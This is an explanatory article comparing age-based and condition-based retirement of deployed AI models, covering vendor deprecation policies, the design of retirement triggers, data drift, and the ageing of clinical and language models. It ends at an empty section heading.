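# Retiring deployed AI models by age or by condition

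## What does it mean to retire an AI model by age or by condition?

Retiring an AI model means ending its service, after which requests to it fail or go to a replacement. There are two basic rules for choosing the date. Under age-based retirement, the model leaves service a set time after its release, whatever its condition. Under condition-based retirement, it leaves when a measurement of the model or its effects crosses a set limit.

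A bank that uses a model to flag fraudulent card payments could replace the model every January, or it could track the share of payments the model gets wrong and replace the model when that share passes 5%. The January rule needs no measurement, and the bank can book staff and testing a year ahead. But the bank will discard models that still work, and if fraudsters change their methods in February, it will run a bad model for eleven months. The 5% rule avoids both problems, provided the bank learns soon enough which payments were fraudulent. Banks often learn this late. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, calls late labels "ubiquitous in credit and fraud settings".

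A trigger consists of a measured quantity and its limit. A bank can also use both rules at once, with a trigger for the faults it can see and an age limit that sets the latest date the model can stay in service, even if monitoring shows no fault.

Engineers faced this choice long before AI companies did. The Dutch grid operator TenneT plans when to replace its high-voltage instrument transformers by calendar age, with a cut-off of 45 years. *Use of survival analysis and simulation to improve maintenance planning* (2023) compared that practice with a rule based on "apparent age", which exceeds calendar age when a unit degrades faster than normal. In the simulation, the condition-based rule was much better when enough maintenance staff were guaranteed, but there was no significant difference between the rules when staff were in short supply. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance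 Deterioration* (Chen and Yuan, 2025) defines the failure of bridges and similar structures as the moment when deterioration crosses a set threshold, which is the same idea as the bank's 5%.

The analogy has a gap, though. Bridges corrode. An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, and numbers do not wear out.

### The thing that leaves service

Those numbers are the model's weights. Training adjusts them, and they determine what output the model gives for an input. A model is deployed when people or programs rely on its outputs in real use. Most users of large commercial models don't have a copy of the weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another.

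A snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, whose weights do not change. Because the undated name gpt-5-mini also exists, a developer asked in a forum post titled *Clarification needed* whether OpenAI was about to shut down only the snapshot or the whole gpt-5-mini family. OpenAI lists both names with a shutdown date of December 11, 2026.

Microsoft, which hosts models from several makers, commits to keeping a model's weights and API fixed once it is generally available, and to making security patches that don't change its outputs. If such a model does worse in its second year than in its first, the cause is probably a change in the world around it.

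Providers divide a model's life into stages but use different names for them. *Model deprecations*, a page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, lists four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A legacy model gets no more updates and may be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended successor. Requests to a retired model return an error. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, lists three stages and uses "legacy" for what Anthropic calls "deprecated".

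| State of the model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In normal service | Active | Active | Generally available | Active |
| Works, but newer models have overtaken it | Legacy | (no such stage) | Legacy (optional) | (no such stage) |
| Works, with retirement approaching | Deprecated | Deprecated | Deprecated | Legacy |
| Requests fail | Retired | Shutdown | Retired | End-of-life |

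Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in two conflicting ways. In its documentation, a "Deprecated" model is still available to existing customers. In its API's status field, "Deprecated" means the model is no longer available, and a model that existing customers can still use is labeled "Deprecating".

### Retraining, replacing and ending service

In January, the bank can retrain its model, which means fitting the same kind of model to last year's payments. It can also replace the model with a different one, perhaps from another supplier, or end the service and have people review the payments. All three options take the old model out of use, and people often talk about them as if they were the same, even though they are quite different.

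Retraining a model tends to leave the surrounding software alone, but replacing it may require changes to that software. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source projects moved off retired commercial models and found that some replacements rejected settings the old model had accepted, so changing the model's name in the code did not restore service. Customers who had fine-tuned the old model (trained it further on their own data) also lost that work, because the tuned version depends on the base model.

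An alarm does not determine which of these to do. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) complain in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* that most monitoring stops at the alarm and leaves the response open. Their system chooses among recalibrating the model, retraining it, rolling back to an earlier version, and handing cases to a person. Retirement is a drastic response, and usually not the first one to try.

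Most research on triggers is about retraining. Dasari's experiments, for instance, compare a fixed schedule, an error threshold and a statistical drift detector as triggers for retraining. How much of this work carries over to retirement?

The part about detection carries over almost whole. Whether a monitor notices a fault does not depend on what its owner does next.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) defines the total cost of a policy as the cost of each retraining times the number of retrainings, plus the cost of each error times the number of errors. As an invented example, say the bank's model checks 100,000 payments a month, a retraining costs $20,000, and a wrong decision costs $2 on average. One retraining then costs as much as 10,000 errors. If the new model's error rate is two percentage points lower, it avoids 2,000 errors a month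 and pays for itself in five months.

That sum also applies when the bank replaces the old model with a different one instead of retraining it, as long as the bank puts in the higher cost of switching and has tested the successor on its own payments. The test matters because a newer model can be better on average but worse at the job the bank needs it for. Regol and colleagues place no constraint on how the new model is produced, and in an experiment on wildlife photographs they allowed a different network design at every step.

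The formula fits poorly when a provider retires a model that other people use, because it assumes that one decision-maker pays for both the switch and the errors. The provider saves its own computing costs, while its customers pay to rewrite and retest their software, so a retirement date that minimises the provider's costs may not minimise the total. If nothing replaces the model, the bank would also have to add a term for the cost of human reviewers, or of the fraud that nobody catches.

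### Who decides

A bank can apply any retirement rule it likes to a classifier it trained itself, but if it rents a model, the maker controls the retirement date. Programmers can usually keep an old software library for as long as they want, whereas a retired commercial model, as Kim points out, "cannot be pinned and kept".

Sometimes the cloud host sets the retirement date instead. AWS warns that its dates may differ from the model maker's, and that only its own apply on its service. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude models. A snapshot retired on one platform can therefore still be in service on another.

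Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have no defined vendor retirement date, so whoever runs a copy decides when to stop. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), which tracks the models that published studies used, puts them in a separate category for this reason. For closed models, OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

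An organisation that uses a model still has its own decisions to make about when to stop using it. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its guidelines for managing AI risk that organisations have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. It also recommends protocols and metrics for decisions to "supersede, bypass or deactivate" a system, as quoted by EPIC, a US privacy group. The second guideline is close to condition-based retirement, with the organisation using the model making the decision.

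The bank can drop a rented model early, on the day its error rate passes 5%, but it normally cannot keep a sound one past the provider's retirement date. Customers who rent therefore miss half the appeal of a condition-based rule, which is that good models stay in use.

### How a model with fixed weights gets worse

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answers. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives an example of each. When a weather model trained on autumn data is used in winter, its inputs change, but any given set of readings still implies the same weather as before. If a model predicts illness from symptoms and a new strain appears, the symptoms may look the same as last year's even though the right diagnosis has changed.

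Researchers call the weather case virtual drift or data drift, and the illness case real drift or concept drift, but they use these terms inconsistently. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes the literature for using "data drift" and "concept drift" interchangeably.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) states that a change in a model's inputs can be detected without labels (the right answers), while a change in the right answers themselves typically cannot. Inputs are therefore easier to monitor, but input drift alone may not mean that the model is failing.

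A bank that replaces its fraud classifier whenever the inputs drift risks discarding a model that still works. Dasari examined a public set of 590,000 card transactions, each described by 428 features. Between the earlier and later halves of the data, 190 features shifted significantly, but the model's performance did not consistently fall.

### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can be wrong in two ways.

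| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Model has got worse | Hit: the bank replaces a bad model | Miss: a bad model stays in service |
| Model is still sound | False alarm: the bank pays to replace a good model | The bank rightly does nothing |

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the bank lowers its limit from 5% to 4%, it will catch more real faults but also react to more bad weeks that weren't caused by a fault.

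Cerqueira and colleagues count a detection as correct only if it falls within an acceptable window around the change, so if the alarm comes too late, the fault counts as a miss. This is surely right for a fraud team, since an accurate alarm in June is little help with money stolen in March. They also point out that the table's bottom-right cell has no natural count, because a monitor that runs continuously has endless moments at which nothing happens. They therefore measure false alarms per unit of time.

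That way of counting matters when judging whether a monitor is good enough. Suppose the bank's check has a 2% chance of a false alarm each week, independently of other weeks. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is then 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. A bank that replaced its model at every alarm would probably replace a sound one within the year, and the January rule would have done the same more simply.

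Some misses come from the choice of measurement rather than noise. In Dasari's card data, 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be wrong only 3.5% of the time and never reach the bank's 5% limit, despite catching no fraud. The bank would do better to track the share of fraud that gets through, though this is harder because fraud is rare and the figure fluctuates. The rarity of fraud also caused false alarms. In 51 of 54 configurations, a standard drift detector calibrated on these data used up its whole retraining budget on them.

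The January rule is not in the table because it involves no detection. The bank uses the rule to keep any fault from lasting more than a year, and accepts that it will retire some good models.

### When a successor wants the hardware

Companies often retire a model because a better or cheaper one exists and they want the hardware it runs on, not because the model has reached a set age or its performance has declined.

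Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Even a model with few users therefore adds to both. AWS notes that makers usually withdraw a model after newer versions become available. OpenAI's email about a batch of 2026 shutdowns, reproduced in a forum post titled *Deprecation notice*, gave better reliability and simpler model selection as the reasons.

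From outside, retiring a model when its replacement is ready looks a lot like retiring it by age, since the oldest models tend to go first. The difference shows when a successor is late. Under an age rule, the old model would be retired anyway, but Microsoft sometimes extends the life of preview models until a suitable replacement is ready. The age at which companies retire their models therefore mostly reflects how fast new ones arrive, and is poor evidence of how long the old ones stay good.

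This kind of retirement is also easier to undo. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and wrote in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that such retirements are necessary because of the cost and complexity of maintaining public access. The company has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, and hopes to offer past models to the public again.

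## How do AI companies decide when to retire a model?

A company usually waits until a newer model is out, then picks a retirement date. Beforehand, it publishes a promise about timing. This may be an earliest retirement date, a fixed date that customers know from the start, or a latest date, which is the same as an age limit. A company can also promise a notice period without committing to how old the model will be when it is retired.

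OpenAI promises customers only that it will give notice before retiring a model. The notice period is at least six months for generally available models, at least three months for image generators and specialised variants (such as its Codex models for programming), and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. The policy allows OpenAI to announce a model's retirement the week after its launch.

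Anthropic promises less notice, at least 60 days, but it also gives each active Claude model a tentative earliest retirement date. For recent models, that date is a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, so its tentative retirement date is "not sooner than November 9, 2027".

Microsoft comes closest to retirement by age. When a model becomes generally available on Foundry, Microsoft's model-hosting service, the company sets a retirement date 18 months ahead, when it will turn the model off for everyone. It stops accepting new customers for the model after 12 months, and it tells customers that it does not grant extensions. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the retirement date, more than a year after setting that date, because a replacement chosen earlier might no longer be the best available when customers have to move.

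Google used to do much the same. In March 2026 Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, still released most stable models with a retirement date, and it had retired all four stable Gemini 1.5 models exactly one year after release. By May Google Cloud had changed the rule, and it now announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)* sets a similar rule for some models on Oracle's cloud, which retire at least six months after their first replacement is released, so a model that is never replaced gets no retirement date.

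Google also sells Gemini models to developers through a separate service, the Gemini API. On the API's deprecations page, Google describes the listed shutdown dates as the earliest possible ones, as quoted in a Hacker News exchange with mijoharas.

AWS also sets minimum periods for availability and notice. For models that joined Bedrock on or after September 7, 2026, it lists an earliest end date, where one applies, and gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days' notice for the rest. Older models come under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which guarantees 12 months on the service and six months' notice. After the first three months of that notice, the model's maker may raise the price for remaining customers.

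The table gives the policies as they stood in late 2026, except for the Microsoft and Google Cloud entries, which date from May.

| Service | Promised time in service | Promised notice | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | None | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Notice only |
| Anthropic's Claude API | Until a "not sooner than" date, a year after release for recent models | 60 days | Floor |
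| Microsoft Foundry | 18 months, or less for some makers' models | Date known at launch; reminder at least 60 days ahead | Fixed date |
| Google Cloud | Until a "not before" date, for some models | Date announced after the next stable version is out | Floor for some models |
| Google's Gemini API | Until the earliest listed date, if there is one | Some, of unstated length | Floor |
| AWS Bedrock, models since September 7, 2026 | Until a "no sooner than" date, for most models | 6 months or 45 days | Floor |
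| AWS Bedrock, older models | 12 months | 6 months | Floor |

None of these companies applies an age limit to every model. Microsoft's fixed retirement date works like an age limit on paper, but in June 2026 the company listed no retirement date for several generally available models, including its own Phi-4, and it was still serving a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

### Where practice departs from the policy

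On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions on January 14, 2027. None of these models is a preview or an obvious specialised variant, so OpenAI's six-month minimum ought to apply. OpenAI did not mention a safety or compliance concern in the announcement that would excuse shorter notice. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI did meet its minimum for GPT-5, giving exactly six months' notice.

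Microsoft's 18-month period has also become shorter for many models. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is scheduled to retire in May 2027, but GPT-5.2, released a month later, is scheduled to retire on December 12, 2026. Microsoft's policy lets some makers set a shorter period, such as 12 months. Still, retiring the newer model five months before the older one is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are retired because they have aged.

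Google has moved its retirement dates both earlier and later. On September 18, 2026, it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, and assured them that the models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice". About six weeks later, on November 2, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. From December 1, it sent requests for them to newer models. Google also postponed the retirement of an image model in the same family from October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027. It announced that change on September 14, 18 days before the original date, in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

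AWS also makes exceptions. In Mumbai and other regions, it moved Claude 3 Sonnet to its legacy stage on October 10, 2026 and set the end of service for November 13, five weeks later, although it promises six months on the same page that lists these dates.

A customer who plans around the published minimum notice period is probably safe most of the time. But the companies make these promises on documentation pages, which they revise. The section on the costs of retirement discusses how much the length of notice matters to users.

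### How long models actually last

Anthropic puts a date in the names of its older snapshots, so readers can estimate how long each one served. The date can be slightly earlier than the release. For example, the date in Haiku 4.5's name is October 1, 2025, but its floor was October 15, 2026, which suggests a release in mid-October. The table covers the retired Claude models with dated names, using Anthropic's dates.

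| Model | Snapshot date | Retired | Months in service | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jul 21, 2025 | 16.7 | 181 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | Jun 20, 2024 | Oct 28, 2025 | 16.3 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | Oct 22, 2024 | Oct 28, 2025 | 12.2 | 76 |
| Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jan 5, 2026 | 22.2 | 189 |
| Haiku 3.5 | Oct 22, 2024 | Feb 19, 2026 | 15.9 | 62 |
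| Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 12.0 | 114 |
| Haiku 3 | Mar 7, 2024 | Apr 20, 2026 | 25.4 | 60 |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 13.0 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12.0 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14.0 | 61 |

The models from 2024 lasted 12 to 25 months, while the five from 2025 that have since retired lasted 12 to 14. Anthropic gave about six months' notice in the first half of 2025, but it has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. Lifespans and notice periods are now both close to the promised minimums, so a one-year minimum now looks much like a rule that retires models at 12 to 14 months.

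Haiku 4.5 is the exception. The earliest date it could be retired was October 15, 2026, but on December 3 it was still active with no retirement date. Anthropic seems to have had no newer small model to replace it during its first year, until Haiku 5.5 (which can be retired no earlier than October 7, 2027) arrived in early October.

Some of Google's recent models last only about two months. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was supposed to run until the end of the year. On October 8, eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began routing requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, calling it its most capable model. According to Releasebot's record of the announcement, Google will deprecate Argon and reroute its requests on December 15, nine weeks after its release and with two weeks' notice.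 Customers' programs should keep running when Google reroutes requests like this, but a different model will answer them.

Jameel Siddiqui assembled a census of 22 model retirements at three providers for *The Retiring Witness*, published on the research archive Zenodo, and found a median life of 16.4 months. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) recomputed the figures from the same file in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* and got a median of 16.45 months and a mean of 18.7. Seventeen of the 22 models lasted less than two years, and lifespans ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months.

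I would be surprised if the true median were wildly different, but

 the census has limits. Ku and Siddiqui call it a sample and not a full list, and they did not check that each release date was the first day customers could use the model on a given service. At least one of the retirement dates was only a plan, which Google later changed. A census of retired models also leaves out those still running, which makes lives look shorter than they are. The spread is more informative than the median. If companies retired models at a set age, the lives would cluster around it, and here the longest is ten times the shortest.

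### The reasons companies give

Anthropic gives capacity as a reason for retiring models, and OpenAI gives reliability and simpler choice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also gives "declining usage" as a reason for a batch of shutdowns announced in September 2025. OpenAI does not explain what it means by reliability, but it may mean the reliability of the whole service, which is easier to run with fewer models.

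Other companies give similar reasons. When Google restricted access to Gemini 2.5, it said it needed to keep enough capacity for old and new applications. In its *AI models maintenance policy* for the models it hosts, the data company Databricks lists popularity, production usage and whether there is a suitable replacement.

Companies can measure usage, so retiring a model because few people use it would be condition-based in a loose sense. But usage measures demand, which the companies themselves reduce. Microsoft and AWS close an ageing model to new customers, and Databricks limits a legacy model to customers who used it in the previous 30 days. A model under these restrictions will lose users even if its answers are as good as ever. None of the companies publishes a usage threshold below which a model must be retired.

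The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT shows how much judgement is involved, since usage figures alone can't determine how few users is few enough to retire a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in 2025 and restored it after paying users complained. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API for the time being. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by then. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users.

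Both OpenAI and Anthropic also say they retire old models as "safer and more capable" ones launch. This is the closest either comes to a reason based on the model's condition. An old model can fall behind a rising standard of safety without changing, and that would be a good reason to retire it. But neither company's retirement page gives safety scores for the old or new models, so outsiders can't tell how much this reason affects the decision.

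The pattern of retirement dates suggests that companies rarely decide when to retire a model by measuring its decline, though they surely monitor their models and may measure decline without publishing the results. On September 30, 2026, AWS moved 26 models from nine makers into its legacy stage, including Llama 3 and its successor Llama 4, and gave them all the same final day, March 30, 2027. OpenAI chose October 23, 2026, for both a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 and a small GPT-4.1 model from April 2025. Models of such different ages are unlikely to all deteriorate at the same time.

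The timing of Anthropic's announcements supports the same conclusion. If its retirement floors fall exactly a year after release, Anthropic deprecated Opus 4.1 eight days after launching Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 4.5 two days after launching Sonnet 5.5. These gaps could be short partly by chance, because Anthropic launched so many models in 2026.

### One snapshot, several retirement dates

GPT-4o's May 13, 2024 snapshot provides a clearer test of whether companies retire models for measured faults, because more than one company served the same weights. If a measured fault had led to its retirement, the companies should have retired it at about the same time.

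| Where customers used the May 2024 snapshot | Retirement date |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Standard deployments | March 31, 2026 |
| Microsoft, general schedule | October 1, 2026 |
| OpenAI's own API | October 23, 2026 |

A Standard deployment runs in a single region. The October date on Microsoft's schedule presumably applies to its other deployment types, such as those with reserved capacity. So the same snapshot was fit for service in one kind of Azure deployment for six months after Microsoft retired it in another.

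Microsoft's account of the March change suggests that it retired the old GPT-4o versions to free capacity for a newer model. GPT-5.1, which had not been available in Standard deployments anywhere before the change, was afterwards available in all eight regions that had offered those versions. Microsoft explains that a new model reaches regional deployments last, "as older models retire and capacity is reallocated".

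The March date applied to every Standard customer at once, whatever they used the model for. It therefore doesn't seem to reflect differences in the data that each host's customers send, though such differences could in principle make a model less useful on one host sooner than on another.

Retirement dates for Claude models also depend on the platform. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on its own API on August 5, 2026, while AWS will serve it until January 8, 2027. Sonnet 4.5 gets a little over four extra months on Bedrock. Dates can differ even between one company's own platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer reports finding no shutdown date for that model on Google's Gemini API but a date of October 20, 2026 on Google Cloud, and asks which is right for a fine-tuned version.

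### Exceptions for safety, security and compliance

Two of the policies allow a company to retire a model because of its condition. OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026 OpenAI also promised to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but that sentence was gone from the page by November. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, with shortened notice, if it finds compliance or security issues in the model.

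These exceptions can carry over to other hosts. GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms, including the exception for safety, so AWS customers could lose it early if OpenAI invokes that exception. When a model's maker gives short notice, Databricks tries to limit the disruption by redirecting requests to a similar version until Databricks' own notice period ends, but only if the replacement costs the same and works with existing code.

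Anthropic's deprecation page has no emergency exception. Read literally, it requires the company to give 60 days' notice before retiring even a publicly released model that turned out to be dangerous, though the company seems very unlikely to wait that long.

None of these retirement policies includes measurements that would trigger an early retirement. OpenAI and Microsoft don't define a "safety concern" or a "security issue", name a test that a deployed model must keep passing, or explain who makes the decision. The exceptions allow each company to act on a fault but don't require it to act at any particular point. Microsoft publishes the date on which it plans to retire GPT-5.2, but not how badly the model would have to behave to be retired sooner. Companies have occasionally withdrawn models for cause, and those cases are the best available evidence of how serious a fault must be before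 a company acts.

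## Does a deployed model get worse as it ages?

When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). If a model's results still worsen with time, the cause must lie outside the weights. The world or the software that runs the model may change, or attackers may learn the model's weak points. Better models may also appear, so that the old one falls behind even though its own performance is the same.

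A retirement date fixed in advance guards against these problems only if failure becomes more likely with age. Engineers track this with the failure rate, the chance that an item that has worked until now will fail in the next short period. Suppose the bank's fraud model starts with an error rate of 3%, which rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month. It will cross the 5% limit around month 20 and almost certainly not in its first year, so replacing it at month 18 makes sense. Now suppose the error rate stays at 3%, but each month there is a 2% chance that a botched software update ruins the model. After 18 good months, the model is exactly as likely to fail next month as a new one, so replacing it on schedule gains the bank nothing. The formula for planned replacement, which the next section explains, requires a rising failure rate.

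### When the world changes

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, proposed the name "AI aging" for the decline in a model's quality after it was last trained. They used 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), for a total of 128 model-dataset pairs.

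They then simulated 20,000 deployments. Each run picked a random launch date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from some random number of days later. The result was a relative error:

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Here MSE is the model's average squared error, t₀ is the launch date and dT is the model's age in days. A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at launch, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled, so its typical error is about 41% larger. The random launch dates stop one bad season from looking like an effect of age.

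Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. They state no cut-off for how much worse a model had to become before it counted, so the 91% may include slight declines as well as severe ones. The figure does not come from a survey of models in use, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against taking it as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Vela and colleagues also chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start, so their figure describes good models in fairly stable conditions.

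The patterns of decline are more useful than the count. Some models performed steadily for years, including one that predicted patient traffic despite a downward drift in the data. Others got worse gradually, with error rising no faster than linearly. Some worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On the same weather data, the neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while the linear regression barely declined. In other cases, the median error barely changed but the gap between good and bad runs widened, so the risk grew without showing in the median. Errors for flight delays and patient waits rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, so an older model could be more accurate than a younger one.

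Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift, because models often failed badly while the plotted data showed little change. They were probably seeing differences in how sensitive models are to drift. A fixed model's average error stays the same if the mix of cases does, so the data must have changed, even if the change was hard to see. Some types of model tolerate such changes better than others. A random forest, for instance, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a share price above the highest in that data. Its forecasts will be too low once the stock climbs past that price, even if the climb is slow and predictable.

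They also plotted the probability, at each age, that a model's error was still less than double its original level. On the two datasets they show, that probability fell with age, but it was not always high even for young models. An age limit would therefore prevent failures in old models but miss the early ones.

### Clinical models

Hospitals have tracked their prediction models for much longer than AI companies have tracked theirs. Researchers grade these models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that the model scores a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the actual rate of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients with a predicted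 risk of 10% have the outcome.

As a model ages, its calibration tends to worsen first. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. The predicted rate rose because patients were older and had higher recorded risk, while the actual rate fell because surgery and aftercare had improved. The model's ranking of patients by risk showed no systematic decline.

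This is close to the bank model whose error rises gradually. The ratio of predicted to actual deaths rose from about 1.4 to 2.7 in ten years. If it rose evenly, it would have passed a hospital's limit of 2 in roughly the fifth year, and the hospital could have scheduled a replacement for the fourth. Van Calster and colleagues report the same pattern in kidney-injury models built on data from 2003 and checked up to 2012. The models' ranking of patients stayed steady, but they increasingly overestimated risk.

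Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The calibration slope in the table should be 1, and a lower value means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| System | AUROC: before launch, months 0–5, later | Calibration slope: before launch, months 0–5, later |
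|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

All four systems declined gradually, although the patients hadn't changed much. Kopanitsa found that the decline in calibration was associated far more with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with patient demographics. The hospital's way of recording data had changed. Because all four systems belonged to one organisation, a single change in record-keeping could have affected several of them at once, so they are weaker evidence for a general rate of ageing than systems from four unrelated hospitals would be.

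Other models have declined so slowly that yearly replacement would be hard to justify by the decline alone. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data reached an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the version trained on 2017 data. The best version was trained on 2013 data. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, which usually holds up as a model ages, so the test may have missed a decline in calibration. In the UK, *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* found that every model it tested declined at a different rate, and that the neural network declined faster than the tree-based models.

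A decline in calibration can also be easy to repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which used a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, where all the predicted risks are too high or too low, from structural drift, where the weight of each risk factor has changed. Statisticians can fix level drift by re-estimating the baseline risk without changing the rest of the model. Many individual risk factors changed in the registry, but the changes partly cancelled out, and the model as a whole had only level drift. A hospital that retired such a model after five years would be discarding a model it could have recalibrated.

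### Language models and newer facts

A language model learns from text up to a training cutoff, so its knowledge becomes more out of date the longer it stays in use. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can affect more than questions about the news, because a model may mix outdated facts into its reasoning on other subjects.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, turned daily news articles into 31,510 forecasting questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. The models' performance fell over that period by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple choice. The decline was smooth, which surprised the researchers, and it persisted when they gave the models recent news articles. If performance fell only because the models lacked information about recent events, the articles should have reduced the decline more.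 Some of the decline may come from the questions, which were different every day and could have become harder.

Medical guidelines are a cleaner test, since a new version replaces an old one on a known date. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matches the current guideline and another matches an outdated one. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, without a sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines are scarce in the training text because fewer people have cited them yet. Giving models search tools changed the results by between −3% and +14%, so search only partly makes up for a model's age.

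*TiEBe* (2025) tested recall of world events and found stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022, then a notable drop for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. This decline looks sudden rather than gradual, but the paper grouped events into periods of two or three years, which is too coarse to tell the difference. Decay also varies by subject. Earlier work reviewed in *TiC-LM* (2025) found strong decay in news, social media and science, and less in food reviews.

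The decline can disappear depending on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific papers published over 26 months, and eight leading models did no worse on papers published after their training cutoffs. The decline appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Exact recall seems to age faster than the ability to reason about a passage, though the questions written by the language model may simply have been easier.

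Models with similar cutoffs can differ widely, even on the same task. *HALLMARK* (2026) had language models check whether citations were genuine. On papers from 2024 and 2025, the false-positive rates of four of nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. Rewording the prompt alone could change the rate by 10 to 37 points, so an organisation might recover much of the loss that way.

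On the whole, outdated knowledge is the strongest argument for retiring models by age, because the decline is common and happens gradually as time passes. It makes a model worse only for some uses, so a model that looks up drug guidelines needs replacing sooner than one that corrects grammar.

### When the software around the weights changes

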